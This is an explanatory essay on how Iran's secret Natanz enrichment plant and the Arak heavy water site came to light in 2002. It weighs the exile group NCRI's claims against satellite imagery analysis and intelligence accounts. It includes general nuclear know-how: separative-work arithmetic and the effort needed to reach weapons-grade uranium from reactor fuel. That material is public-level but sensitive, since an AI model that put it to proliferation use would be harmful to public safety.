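# The 2002 disclosure of Iran's Natanz enrichment site and its confirmation by commercial satellite images

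## Enrichment, inspection rules and commercial satellites in 2002

Natanz is a town in central Iran and the site of the country's main uranium enrichment plant, which Iran began building without announcing it. On 14 August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), held a press conference in Washington and named Natanz and a second site, near Arak, as secret nuclear facilities. In December the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), a small Washington research organization, released commercial satellite images of both sites. The Institute thought Natanz was more likely to be an enrichment plant than the fuel factory the exiles had described. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks civil nuclear activities, visited Natanz in February 2003.

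Accounts differ on who found Natanz. Some credit the exiles, some credit intelligence services that knew earlier, and some credit the independent analysts who bought satellite images. The answer bears on whether satellites can find a secret facility or can only check what somebody has already said about it. Governments that want to track AI computing would face the same question about a data center that another state hides.

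### What a centrifuge plant does

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, and 0.7 percent is the lighter uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight.

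*How a Centrifuge Works*, by Oelrich and Barzashka, describes the usual enrichment method. The uranium is first converted into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at about 56 degrees Celsius. The gas enters a centrifuge, a tube that spins at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. Heavier molecules become slightly more concentrated near the wall, and lighter ones near the axis. Heating one end of the tube makes the gas flow along the axis and back along the wall, which carries uranium-235 toward one end and uranium-238 toward the other. Thin pipes then draw off slightly enriched gas at one end and slightly depleted gas at the other.

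A single centrifuge enriches uranium gas only slightly and handles very little of it. Operators therefore run many centrifuges side by side as a stage and feed the enriched gas from each stage into the next. This arrangement is called a cascade, and one that supplies a large reactor may need several thousand centrifuges.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of enriching uranium, which depends on the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the leftover material (tails). Each kilogram with a uranium-235 share x is assigned the value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed. According to Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, making a kilogram of 5 percent reactor fuel from natural uranium with tails at 0.3 percent takes 7.29 SWU and 11.75 kilograms of feed,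 while a kilogram of 93 percent bomb material takes 202 SWU and 232 kilograms of feed.

A state that already has reactor fuel is much closer to having bomb material than the nearly 28-fold difference in effort in those figures suggests. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) shows why by counting atoms. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others raises the share to 5 percent. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 percent, and after a further 27 are removed, 7 of the 8 remaining atoms are uranium-235. Holdren similarly calculates that a state starting from 5 percent fuel has already done 71 percent of the work for a bomb.

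A large power reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which takes about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) to enrich. A simple gun-type bomb takes roughly 10,000 SWU, and a more efficient implosion weapon about half that. A plant sized to fuel one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium each year for about fifteen gun-type bombs or nearly thirty implosion weapons. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs; Oelrich and Barzashka point out that only the piping between them changes.

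That piping is indoors, so a photograph of the roof can't show whether a plant makes reactor fuel or bomb material. Power use doesn't help much either. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with about 50 for modern centrifuges. Even at Holdren's higher figure of 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours, the centrifuges for one large reactor draw only around 2 megawatts, a load that could come from an ordinary factory.

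### Heavy water and the plutonium route

Arak raised a separate worry about plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which can also be used in a bomb. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. Ordinary water works if the fuel is enriched. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, works well enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium, so a state with such a reactor can make plutonium without enriching uranium.

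Plutonium produced in a reactor stays in the spent fuel, and only a reprocessing plant can separate it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the reactor later planned for Arak was a concern because its spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran said that it would use the reactor to make medical isotopes and would not reprocess the spent fuel.

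In 2002 a heavy water plant in Iran was suspicious mainly because the country had no evident use for heavy water. The Institute noted that the power reactor under construction at Bushehr did not need it and that Iran's research reactors used none, or too little to justify a production plant. This suggested an undeclared reactor. In May 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to build a heavy water reactor.

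### When Iran had to report a new plant

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspection rules for nuclear material. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) applies those rules to the material itself and makes accounting for it the central measure, so there is nothing to account for in a hall that contains no nuclear material.

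Technical annexes called the Subsidiary Arrangements set the reporting deadlines. Iran's version required it to send design information on a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material went in, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Until then, Iran could dig, pour concrete and install centrifuges without having to tell the inspectors.

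This was the standard text until 1992. Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that six months was too short for the IAEA to plan and prepare its safeguards. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a facility as soon as it decides to build it. The Institute wrote in December 2002 that many other governments had agreed to earlier notice, though it described the new deadline as six months before construction. Acton reports that by 2009 every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had accepted the revised rule. Iran did not accept it until 26 February 2003.

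The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement from this rule, though people often confuse the two. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in May 1997, in response to the weapons efforts of Iraq and North Korea. A state that adopts the protocol declares its whole range of nuclear fuel activities and gives inspectors wider access. Adoption is voluntary, and only 35 states had a protocol in force by 10 June 2003, according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy. Iran was not among them. The IAEA acknowledged that, without a protocol in force, it had limited ability to vouch for the absence of undeclared activities.

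Building at Natanz without announcing it was therefore not automatically a breach. Iran did not have to declare the heavy water plant at Arak at all, because the standard agreement does not count such plants as nuclear facilities. The IAEA's June 2003 list of Iran's failures covered uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and the places where it had handled and stored that uranium, but did not include the construction at Natanz.

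Iran told the IAEA that the smaller pilot plant at Natanz would start operating in June 2003. If uranium was to go in from the start, the 180-day deadline fell around December 2002, about two months before Iran declared the plant.

### The exile group in Washington

The NCRI is the political front of the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an armed opposition movement that dates from the early 1960s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Mojahedin-e-Khalq (MEK) or People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI)* (2025), the MEK fought the Shah, took part in the 1979 revolution and then turned against the new Islamic Republic. Its leaders fled to France in 1981 and founded the NCRI there as a government-in-exile. In 1986 they moved to Iraq and sided with Saddam Hussein in his war against Iran. Until 2003 Saddam supplied all of the MEK's military aid and most of its money.

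The State Department put the MEK on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations in October 1997 and added the NCRI as an alias two years later. In late 2001, the Village Voice reported that the NCRI still had an office in the National Press Building, a few blocks from the White House, and that it had supporters in Congress and was challenging the listing in court. Its congressional liaison was Alireza Jafarzadeh, who would speak at the August 2002 press conference. Treasury agents did not close the Washington offices until August 2003, Dawn reported.

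This history gave the MEK a strong motive to accuse Tehran, so officials had good reason to want its claims checked. The MEK says it gets its nuclear information from people inside Iran, but outsiders have no reliable information about its activities there.

IAEA inspectors needed the Iranian authorities to give them physical access, as Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) point out in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*. The Institute had no inspection rights. It worked from purchased images and technical knowledge and, by its own account, from confidential sources.

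### Buying a satellite image in 2002

Private buyers had only recently gained access to images sharp enough for such work. The American satellite Ikonos, in orbit since September 1999, had a resolution of 82 centimeters, meaning that each pixel covered a square of ground that wide. QuickBird followed in October 2001. ESA's *About QuickBird-2* gives it a resolution of 61 centimeters and a scene 16.5 kilometers on a side. An analyst can make out trucks, walls, roofs and excavations at that resolution. A centrifuge about 20 centimeters wide would be too small to make out even in the open, because it is narrower than a single pixel.

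Customers could buy an existing QuickBird image or order a new one. DigitalGlobe, the satellite's owner, made its archive searchable on the web in May 2002 and cut the price of black-and-white images to $22.50 per square kilometer, according to SpaceDaily's *DigitalGlobe Cuts Prices For Satellite Imagery* (2002). The smallest archive order was 25 square kilometers, so a picture of one site cost less than $600. For a new image, the company could point the satellite at the target. According to *Quickbird*, a guide from the US ocean agency NOAA, delivery could take 7 to 365 days, and clouds might hide up to a fifth of the picture.

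Clouds were an obstacle to satellite photography. GlobalSecurity.org, in *Bushehr*, counts 12 attempts between February 2000 and January 2003 to use the Ikonos satellite to photograph Iran's declared power reactor, whose location was well known, and 8 of these were free of cloud.

Searching all of Iran, which covers about 1.65 million square kilometers, would have required some 6,000 QuickBird scenes, and a single complete set would have cost about $37 million at the 2002 archive price. SpaceDaily's *DigitalGlobe Commences Full Commercial Operations* (2002) reported that the company expected its archive to cover a significant part of the Earth's surface by the end of that year. The archive could therefore contain a picture of a secret site without anyone knowing what it showed.

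### Leads, discovery, identification and confirmation

"Finding" a site can mean receiving a lead about it, confirming it, or identifying it. Suppose a caller tells a town's health inspector that someone is running an unlicensed restaurant in a basement on Mill Street. The call is a lead, which is outside information about where to look. The inspector goes there and sees a kitchen vent and a stack of food crates. This is confirmation, which is independent evidence that the place exists and fits the claim. If she then sees flour sacks and a bread oven and works out that the place is a bakery, she has made an identification, which means determining what a known site is for.

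Discovering Natanz by satellite would have meant finding it without a lead. That requires broad-area search, the scanning of a large territory without knowing where the target is. This works only if the target has a signature, an outward feature that sets its kind of facility apart from others.

The Institute confirmed the location the exiles had given for Natanz and corrected their account of what the site was for, much as the inspector in this example confirmed the caller's address and corrected the caller about the business.

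### Main events, August 2002 to February 2003

- **14 August 2002:** The NCRI named Natanz and Arak at its Washington press conference.
- **16–20 September 2002:** At the IAEA's General Conference, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei asked Iran about both sites, and Iran agreed to a visit.
- **October 2002:** The date first set for the visit passed without one.
- **12 December 2002:** CNN reported on the two sites and the Institute's satellite images.
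- **December 2002:** Iran called off another planned visit by ElBaradei.
- **21–22 February 2003:** ElBaradei visited Natanz, and Iran declared two enrichment plants there.
- **26 February 2003:** Iran confirmed by letter that it accepted the stricter reporting rule.

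## The case that the exile group exposed the sites

The public argument about Natanz began with the exile group, the NCRI. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher who gives the group little credit, accepts this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). The IAEA had been inspecting other Iranian facilities since the mid-1970s, but Iran had told it nothing about Natanz or the plant at Arak. In September 2002, ElBaradei asked Iran's vice president, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, whether Iran was building the two sites "as reported in the media in August 2002," as the IAEA later put it, and Aghazadeh agreed to a visit.

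The group's supporters claim more. Gobadi's *NCRI-US conference calls for a firm policy vis-à-vis Iran*, a sympathetic account of a 2022 anniversary event, credits the announcement with triggering the IAEA's first inspections of Iranian nuclear sites and leading to six Security Council sanctions resolutions. The first claim is wrong because IAEA inspections in Iran began more than 25 years earlier. The second omits the years of IAEA reports and Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment that preceded the Council's first sanctions in December 2006. More credibly, Gobadi reports that Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, acknowledged at the event that the announcement had been important.

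### The speech of 14 August 2002

In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, Jafarzadeh (2002) gave names, street addresses and road directions that others could check. The table compares his main claims with what inspectors saw in 2003, what Iran told them, and the people and companies listed in the annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)*, which froze their assets. "Untested" marks a claim that this evidence does not settle.

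| Jafarzadeh's claim | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A secret nuclear site lies on the old Kashan–Natanz road, 40 km southeast of Kashan | Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz in February 2003 | Right |
| Iran disguises it as a project against desertification | None | Untested |
| Kala-Electric is a front company for the site | Iran admitted that the company's workshop had made centrifuge parts | Right |
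| The company's office is at 33 Fifteenth Street, Tehran | Inspectors visited a workshop in Tehran, but their reports give no street address | Untested |
| Dawood Agha-Jani runs both Natanz and Kala-Electric | The 2006 annex has him as head of the Natanz pilot plant | Right on Natanz, untested on the company |
| Builders will finish at Natanz in three months | Both plants were still under construction six months later | Wrong |
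| A heavy water project stands on the river at Khondab, near Arak | Iran confirmed a heavy water plant under construction at Khondab | Right |
| Work at Khondab began in 1996 | Iran dated its decision to build a heavy water reactor to the mid-1990s | Plausible, untested |
| The Mesbah Energy Company is the front for Arak | The 2006 annex links the company to the Arak reactor | Right |
| Behnam Asgarpour is operational manager at Arak | The 2006 annex gives him the same post | Right |
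| Daryoush Sheibani heads Mesbah | The 2006 annex names a different director, four years later | Untested |
| The IAEA knows nothing about either site | Western officials said that the United States had already told it | Disputed |

The matches with the annex are weaker evidence than they look. Linzer (2006) reported in *Seeking Iran Intelligence, U.S. Tries Google* that the CIA had refused to supply names for the sanctions list, so the State Department had a junior officer search the web for terms such as "Iran and nuclear." The CIA then approved a handful of the results. Such a search could easily have turned up the exiles' own publications. The annex uses the same spelling as the August speech, "Dawood Agha-Jani," whereas the group wrote "Davood Aqajani" a few months later.

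Still, the drafters had other material. European officials told Linzer that they had reached nearly identical lists without Google, and the different director for Mesbah did not come from the speech. The UN Security Council (2025) still listed Agha-Jani as head of the pilot plant, with a birth date and passport number. But for his post at Kala-Electric, Iran Watch's *Dawood Agha-Jani*, a profile on a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, cites only the NCRI. Iran acknowledged the two locations and Kala-Electric's role to the IAEA, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the annex.

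The three-month forecast was wrong for both plants at Natanz, but less so for the pilot plant. By February 2003 the pilot plant was close to completion, and workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings. The main plant, designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges, was not due to receive any until early 2005. Jafarzadeh may have passed on a real building schedule that later slipped, or one that covered only part of the site.

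Much of the rest of the speech is hard to check. Jafarzadeh described a quarrel between Iran's atomic energy organization and the Kashan governor's office, and said guards had kept a deputy provincial governor out of the site. He also said Iran could test a nuclear weapon within several years and led the region in producing and storing biological weapons. An official listening in August 2002 could not have told from the speech alone which parts were reliable.

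### A correct location and a mistaken purpose

Jafarzadeh's published text does not mention enrichment at Natanz. The following day, Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the group's claim that Natanz was a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. The group repeated this in a written update, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), which said the site was built to produce nuclear fuel and supply reactors.

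A fuel factory in the usual sense takes uranium that another plant has already enriched and turns it into pellets and rods. It does not raise the share of uranium-235, so it cannot make bomb material out of natural uranium. A generous reader could still call the exiles' description of Natanz as a fuel factory vague rather than wrong, since enrichment is one step in making most reactor fuel. The exiles were calling Natanz a "uranium enrichment plant" by May 2003, three months after Iran had declared it as one.

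The update, dated 1 December 2002, shows how uneven the group's knowledge was. It described the chemical process at Arak, in which deuterium passes between water and hydrogen sulfide gas, and towers 48 meters high with 70 perforated trays in each. It described the Natanz building as two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, some 8 meters underground and protected by 2.5 meters of concrete, but did not describe the machines that would go inside. An informant among the builders or local officials might know only this much, but a foreign intelligence service could also have left out the machines because they were the most sensitive part.

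Knowing the site's location was far more useful to a buyer of satellite images than knowing its purpose. The location reduced the area to examine from all of Iran to the smallest area a customer could order, which was about 66,000 times smaller. A tip that Iran was building a centrifuge plant, with no location, would have been more alarming, but buyers could not have used it to choose an image. Once analysts had the right image, they could reconsider what the buildings were for, as the Institute did in December.

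The mistake could still have done damage. A fuel factory is less urgent than an enrichment plant, and a government or inspectorate with little time might have given the site lower priority.

### Later claims

The Congressional Research Service (2003) counted three press conferences within about a year at which the group named alleged secret sites. At one of these, on 27 May 2003, the group named two places near Hashtgerd, west of Tehran. According to the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Newly-Detected Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2003), Iran was testing several centrifuges in a hall at Lashkar-Abad and had hidden another nuclear facility in an orchard warehouse at Ramandeh. Both sites were allegedly meant to support Natanz and replace it if an enemy bombed it.

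Iran turned down an IAEA request to visit in July and let inspectors in on 12 August. The IAEA reported that Ramandeh was mainly a center for agricultural studies. Lashkar-Abad was a laser laboratory where inspectors saw no enrichment work. Both claims looked weak at that point.

Iran changed its account in the autumn. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran told inspectors that it had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment at Lashkar-Abad in 2000 and had run experiments there from October 2002 to January 2003. Laser enrichment separates isotopes with finely tuned light instead of spinning cylinders. Iran had dismantled the equipment in May, the month of the press conference, and did not show it to inspectors until 28 October.

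The group was therefore right about Lashkar-Abad, at least on the location and on enrichment. Its published text mentions only centrifuges, but the Congressional Research Service associated the announcement with lasers, and the IAEA wrote of open-source reports about both methods. The exiles may have said more aloud than they published. The case also shows that a first inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence against a claim when the state has had eleven weeks to clear the building.

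Gobadi quotes an NCRI official who counts more than 100 such revelations and says that most have appeared in IAEA reports. An appearance in a report is weak evidence that a revelation was accurate, because Ramandeh also appeared in one, where it was described as an agricultural center.

### Lavizan-3

The group's clearest failure came in 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear program with world powers. AFP's *Iran opposition unveils 'secret' Tehran nuclear site* (2015) reports that on 24 February Jafarzadeh accused Iran of developing advanced centrifuges at "Lavizan-3," a secret site in the northeastern suburbs of Tehran, and showed reporters satellite images from Google Maps. The Washington Times (2015) reported the group's claim that the underground site had been in use since 2008. Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that US officials knew about the facility, but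 "it has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility."

The address belonged to Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards. In *Overview*, Lewis describes how he and other outside analysts checked the claim. Google Earth had 30 images of the site, including seven from 2004 to 2008, the years in which the group said Iran had built the underground halls. None showed a pit. On flat ground, builders usually dig one, put up the structure inside it and cover it with earth, as they did at Natanz.

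Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, looked for signs of a working plant. Warm air from underground halls should melt the snow above them, but winter images showed no bare patches. Baxter also found no electrical substation and no tunnel entrance for trucks. More than a dozen images over ten years showed no motor vehicles on the grounds.

The missing substation is weaker evidence than Baxter suggests, because centrifuges use so little power that a small research hall could run on an ordinary supply. Baxter also allowed that an experimental facility would need less truck access than a full plant, and the group had alleged research as well as enrichment. The undisturbed ground is much harder to explain, because a builder can disguise a finished hall more easily than the digging. Lewis, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, still concludes only that the images raised serious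 doubts about the allegation but did not conclusively disprove it.

Other open sources further weakened the group's claim. The group had released a photograph of a lead-lined door, supposedly installed underground to keep radiation in. Analysts found the same picture on the website of an Iranian company that makes vault doors, and windows in the full image showed that the door was not underground. An enrichment plant would not need such a door anyway because, as Baxter points out, a few sheets of paper would stop the alpha radiation that uranium gives off. Tamara Patton, a researcher who built computer models from photographs of known centrifuge plants, found that the four narrow halls the group described would leave very little room for the supporting equipment.

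Lewis then found a foreign contractor who had uploaded location traces from his travels to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. The traces put him inside the Matiran site on consecutive days in 2014 and showed him driving without delay past the spots where the group said there were roadblocks. He told Lewis that the site made identity documents and received a steady stream of foreign contractors. His account could not rule out a hidden basement, since his hosts might not have shown him one. But together with ten years of undisturbed ground and a misattributed photograph, his evidence left the claim with almost no support. The US government said it did not believe the claim.

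The exiles identified real sites at both Natanz and Lavizan-3 but were mistaken about what each site was for. At Natanz, anyone who looked still found large buried halls that Iran had not explained. At Lavizan-3, the evidence supported an ordinary explanation for the buildings.

These cases don't give a success rate for the group, because it chose what to announce and outsiders chose what to check. Its record should also be compared with that of governments. In 2007 diplomats in Vienna told the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. Calls U.S. Data on Iran's Nuclear Aims Unreliable*) that most of the intelligence the United States had shared with the IAEA had proved inaccurate, and that none of it had led to significant discoveries inside Iran. Inspectors had reason to check the exiles' claims individually, as they did with tips from governments.

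### Whether publication matters more than knowing first

The main objection to the exiles' claim is that they only repeated what somebody else had given them. According to Lewis's 2006 reconstruction, US intelligence already knew about the centrifuge program, watched the digging at Natanz and informed the IAEA. Somebody then leaked the information to the NCRI, which garbled the details. Other accounts name Israel as the source.

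Lewis gives no direct evidence for the leak. The speech also contains details that no satellite could have recorded, such as the office addresses and the deputy governor's wasted trip. But an intelligence service with informants in Iran could have collected those details, so the contents of the speech cannot show where they came from.

Even if the objection is right, the exiles can reply that publication changed events in a way that secret knowledge had not. Governments hesitate to use intelligence when doing so might reveal how they got it. Linzer reported, for example, that US, French and British officials working on the sanctions list avoided names they would have had to justify with secret information, and instead chose people with publicly known jobs. After the press conference, ElBaradei could ask Aghazadeh about Natanz based on news reports, without exposing anyone's source.

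Hibbs (2013), in *Nooks and Crannies in Iran*, suggests that an announcement may also keep Iran from using a site, even if nobody has shown that the site is nuclear. In July 2013 the MEK announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear installation at Damavand, near Tehran, but did not specify its purpose. Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst who called the group's track record "mixed," suspected that intelligence agencies had known of the site for some time and had leaked it to stop Iran from ever using it. Once the location was public, Iran could hardly put a secret enrichment plant there. Hibbs said he had no facts to prove this suspicion.

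It is hard to say how much publication changed for Natanz. If the IAEA already had the information, ElBaradei might have raised it with Aghazadeh without the exiles' help, since both attended the agency's General Conference in September. Under the old reporting rule, Iran had to declare the pilot plant by around December 2002, four months after the press conference. If Iran intended to meet that deadline, the exiles gained the inspectors a few months at most. But Iran had concealed its 1991 uranium imports for more than a decade, and the inspectors gained much more time if it meant to hide Natanz in the same way.

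## The case that intelligence services already knew

The best evidence that the United States found Natanz before the exiles spoke is a report by Mark Hibbs in the trade newsletter Nuclear Fuel on 23 December 2002. Hibbs wrote that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had suspected for about a year that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Unnamed Western officials told him that the suspicion came partly from high-resolution reconnaissance images and was supported by information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the article, the United States gave the IAEA a small part of these findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites.

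Lewis based his 2006 Arms Control Wonk reconstruction on this report. He added that Washington briefed the IAEA when commercial photographs of the digging would be most incriminating. A photograph would have shown much less once builders had covered the halls with earth.

John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, told PBS that Iran had made its enrichment work public only after opponents of the regime revealed it. The NCRI issued a press release presenting the remark as confirmation that it had been first. In *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, Lewis (2007) repeated the chronology and replied that Negroponte had not become director until April 2005. Negroponte's remark was also about when Iran admitted to the work, not when the United States learned of it.

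Hibbs's dates are approximate. A year before his article was December 2001, so his sources would have had to be wrong by about eight months for the American suspicion to have begun after the press conference. Six months before the article, when the US reportedly told the IAEA, was late June 2002, only seven weeks before the exiles spoke. If an official said "about six months" when the true figure was a little over four, the IAEA was told after the press conference. It is therefore more certain that US analysts suspected Natanz before August than that they had told the IAEA by then.

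Hibbs's report has two advantages over officials' later statements. He published it before the invasion of Iraq, when US intelligence agencies did not yet have a reputation to repair after their failure over Iraq's weapons. He also had sources on both sides of the exchange, including IAEA officials who described what the agency had done with the coordinates. But his sources were still speaking after the fact, since CNN had reported on the Institute's images eleven days earlier, and officials responsible for monitoring Iran would not have wanted to look surprised.

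### What the IAEA had before August

According to the IAEA officials, the agency assigned a few staff in Vienna to check the American information against commercial satellite photographs of the two sites. If they started soon after the briefing, they were examining images of Natanz weeks before the exiles named it in public and months before the Institute released its own pictures. The staff had coordinates, so they were confirming a lead, as the Institute later did with the exiles' directions.

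Lewis adds that ElBaradei confirmed the six months to the Associated Press in December 2002. But at a press briefing in Vienna, after his visit to Iran had been postponed to February 2003, ElBaradei said that recent reports about Iran "have not come as a surprise to the IAEA." According to the IAEA's summary, he explained that the agency had been in discussions with Iranian authorities for six months. He may have meant the same six months both times, in which case his statement to the Associated Press was about contacts with Iran and does not confirm an American briefing.

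On the eve of ElBaradei's visit, David Albright, the Institute's president, wrote in *Iran at a Nuclear Crossroads* (2003) that the IAEA had not known about Natanz until the exile group revealed it in the summer of 2002. He wrote that the agency then used information from commercial satellites and member states to work out during the fall that the site was an enrichment plant. Albright and Hibbs agree on the agency's methods but disagree on whether it started before or after the press conference.

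Albright did not say how he knew the order of events. He could easily have been unaware of a briefing that only a handful of people in Vienna worked on, or he may have been repeating the public version. Hibbs's account is more specific and came from officials inside the agency, so it is the better guide, though it is still a single report. A dated purchase order or invoice for the IAEA's first image of Natanz would show which of them was right.

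The IAEA's first formal step came after the press conference. The Institute for Science and International Security later recalled that the agency quickly wrote to Iran about the exiles' allegation. This timing doesn't show whether the IAEA had held the coordinates since June. It could have waited about two months for a public source to cite, in order to protect the government that had tipped it off, but it would have acted at the same time if it had known nothing until August.

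The IAEA had little information about the inside of the buildings. Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006) includes another passage from Hibbs, which Paul Kerr, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, pointed out. Officials in Vienna expected an enrichment plant at Natanz to need "a number of years at least" before it could run. One of them thought the halls might be empty and worried that ElBaradei was taking a political risk by going there, since he would have to tell the world something afterward.

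A US State Department official said that the IAEA team was "taken aback" during the February visit by how advanced the work was, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA 'Taken Aback' By Speed Of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Kerr concluded that the United States had probably told the agency about the structures and some of the purchases, but that Washington either did not know how far Iran had got or did not mention it. Even on the most favorable reading, the agency knew only a location and a probable purpose in advance.

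### Official statements and their silences

On the day of the exiles' press conference, State Department spokesman Philip Reeker declined to comment on their accusations because they involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association. His response is almost no evidence that Washington already knew, because spokesmen give that answer so often.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, went further in March 2003, telling an interviewer that the United States had shared intelligence with the IAEA, according to Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel*. This supports the part of Hibbs's report about cooperation, but Kerr's summary doesn't say when the sharing took place, so it could have happened in the seven months between the press conference and the interview.

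The most often cited statement is by George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, in a speech at Georgetown University on 5 February 2004, published as Tenet (2004), in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Near the end he briefly discussed Iran, saying he could not go into detail but claiming that Iran's recent admissions had confirmed US assessments. He then called it "flat wrong to say that we were 'surprised' by reports from the Iranian opposition" the previous year.

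The words "last year" complicate the case, because the previous year was 2003 and the exiles named Natanz in August 2002. They made further announcements in 2003, including the one about Lashkar-Abad in May, and Tenet did not name any site. He may have got the year wrong or been referring to the later claims. Kerr quotes the sentence without "last year," so readers who see only that version have no reason to notice the problem. Even if Tenet did mean Natanz, an agency that expected Iran to have such a plant could be unsurprised by the report without having known where the plant was.

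Tenet gave the speech to defend the CIA's judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which searchers had failed to find in the ten months since Baghdad fell. He acknowledged that analysts had missed a notice warning that one of their sources had fabricated information. He mentioned Iran in a list of successes meant to show how reliable US intelligence was elsewhere. He therefore had a motive to describe the agency's record on Iran as generously as the facts allowed, and no listener could check it.

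The CIA had been less assertive in writing. Every six months it sent Congress a public report on foreign weapons programs, the *Unclassified Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Technology*. In the report for the second half of 2002, the agency claimed no credit for disclosing or confirming the two plants. It wrote that an Iranian opposition group had disclosed them in August, and that press reports using commercial imagery had then confirmed them and clarified that the "fuel" plant was for enrichment.

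This is the best documentary evidence against foreknowledge, but it is not very strong. The report opens with a notice that it leaves out details found in classified reports and briefings. Crediting the exiles and the press allowed the agency to discuss Natanz in public without revealing what it had learned from its own satellites and informants. Lewis similarly argues that the exiles' story survived because US officials did not want to show how they knew. But that explanation fits any amount of official silence, so the silence can't count as evidence of foreknowledge either.

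Lewis also cites reports in the same series from before August 2002, in which the CIA warned that Iran was using its civil program to justify acquiring technology suited to making bomb material. The warning shows a general suspicion but doesn't point to a particular site, and the CIA used nearly the same wording in its report for late 2002.

On 16 March 2005, President George W. Bush told reporters that Iran's program had come to light because a dissident group "pointed it out to the world," and White House aides later confirmed that he meant the NCRI. Two months later, current and former senior national security officials told Newsweek that US agencies had covered all of the MEK's major nuclear revelations in classified reports, based on other sources, before the group announced them. In an earlier item, which Kerr quotes, Newsweek had made this claim only about the August 2002 disclosure.

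The narrower claim is easier to believe, because "all the major revelations" would cover several years of announcements of very mixed quality, and the officials did not list them. They also asked Newsweek not to name them. Their willingness to contradict the president makes their account slightly more credible, but if they felt he had given others credit for their work, they had a motive to contradict him whether or not their account was accurate. Tenet and Newsweek's sources also spoke for the same small group of agencies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses would be.

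### A source among Iran's suppliers

In the summer of 2006, the journalist Ron Suskind published what Lewis regarded as the last missing piece of evidence. Suskind wrote in *The One Percent Doctrine* that US intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify customers. Khan was a Pakistani engineer who had once worked for a Dutch company in the enrichment business and later sold centrifuge technology abroad. UN inspectors found that Iran had used blueprints from Khan to begin building its centrifuges.

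Tenet's speech supports the general claim. He said that American spies had penetrated Khan's network over several years and confirmed that it was delivering centrifuges. He listed Iran among the countries the network had offered its goods to, but he did not mention Tinner or connect the operation with Natanz.

A source like this could explain why US analysts were confident that Iran had a secret centrifuge program. Lewis thinks it also helps explain why the Clinton administration worked so hard to stop foreign help for Iran's uranium conversion plant at Esfahan, which would make the gas that centrifuges need. But a supplier who knows what the customer ordered, and perhaps where the crates went, may not know where the customer will install the machines, particularly if the goods go first to a front company with a workshop in Tehran. Tinner's reporting would have suggested that a plant existed,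 but someone would still have had to find it.

### Accounts that credit Israel

Lewis did not say who he thought had leaked the American findings to the exiles. Several other writers say the exiles' information came from Israel, though their evidence varies widely.

Connie Bruck published the earliest detailed version in the New Yorker in March 2006, in a passage that Powerbase's *Mujahideen-e Khalq* reproduces. An unnamed Iranian-American activist told her that Israel had first offered the information to a monarchist group, whose leaders turned it down because they thought Iranians would resent them for exposing the program. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the late Shah's son Reza Pahlavi, confirmed part of this under his own name. He said the information had come from "a friendly government" and had gone to more than one opposition group. When Bruck asked whether he meant Israel, he smiled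 and said the government did not want to be the public source.

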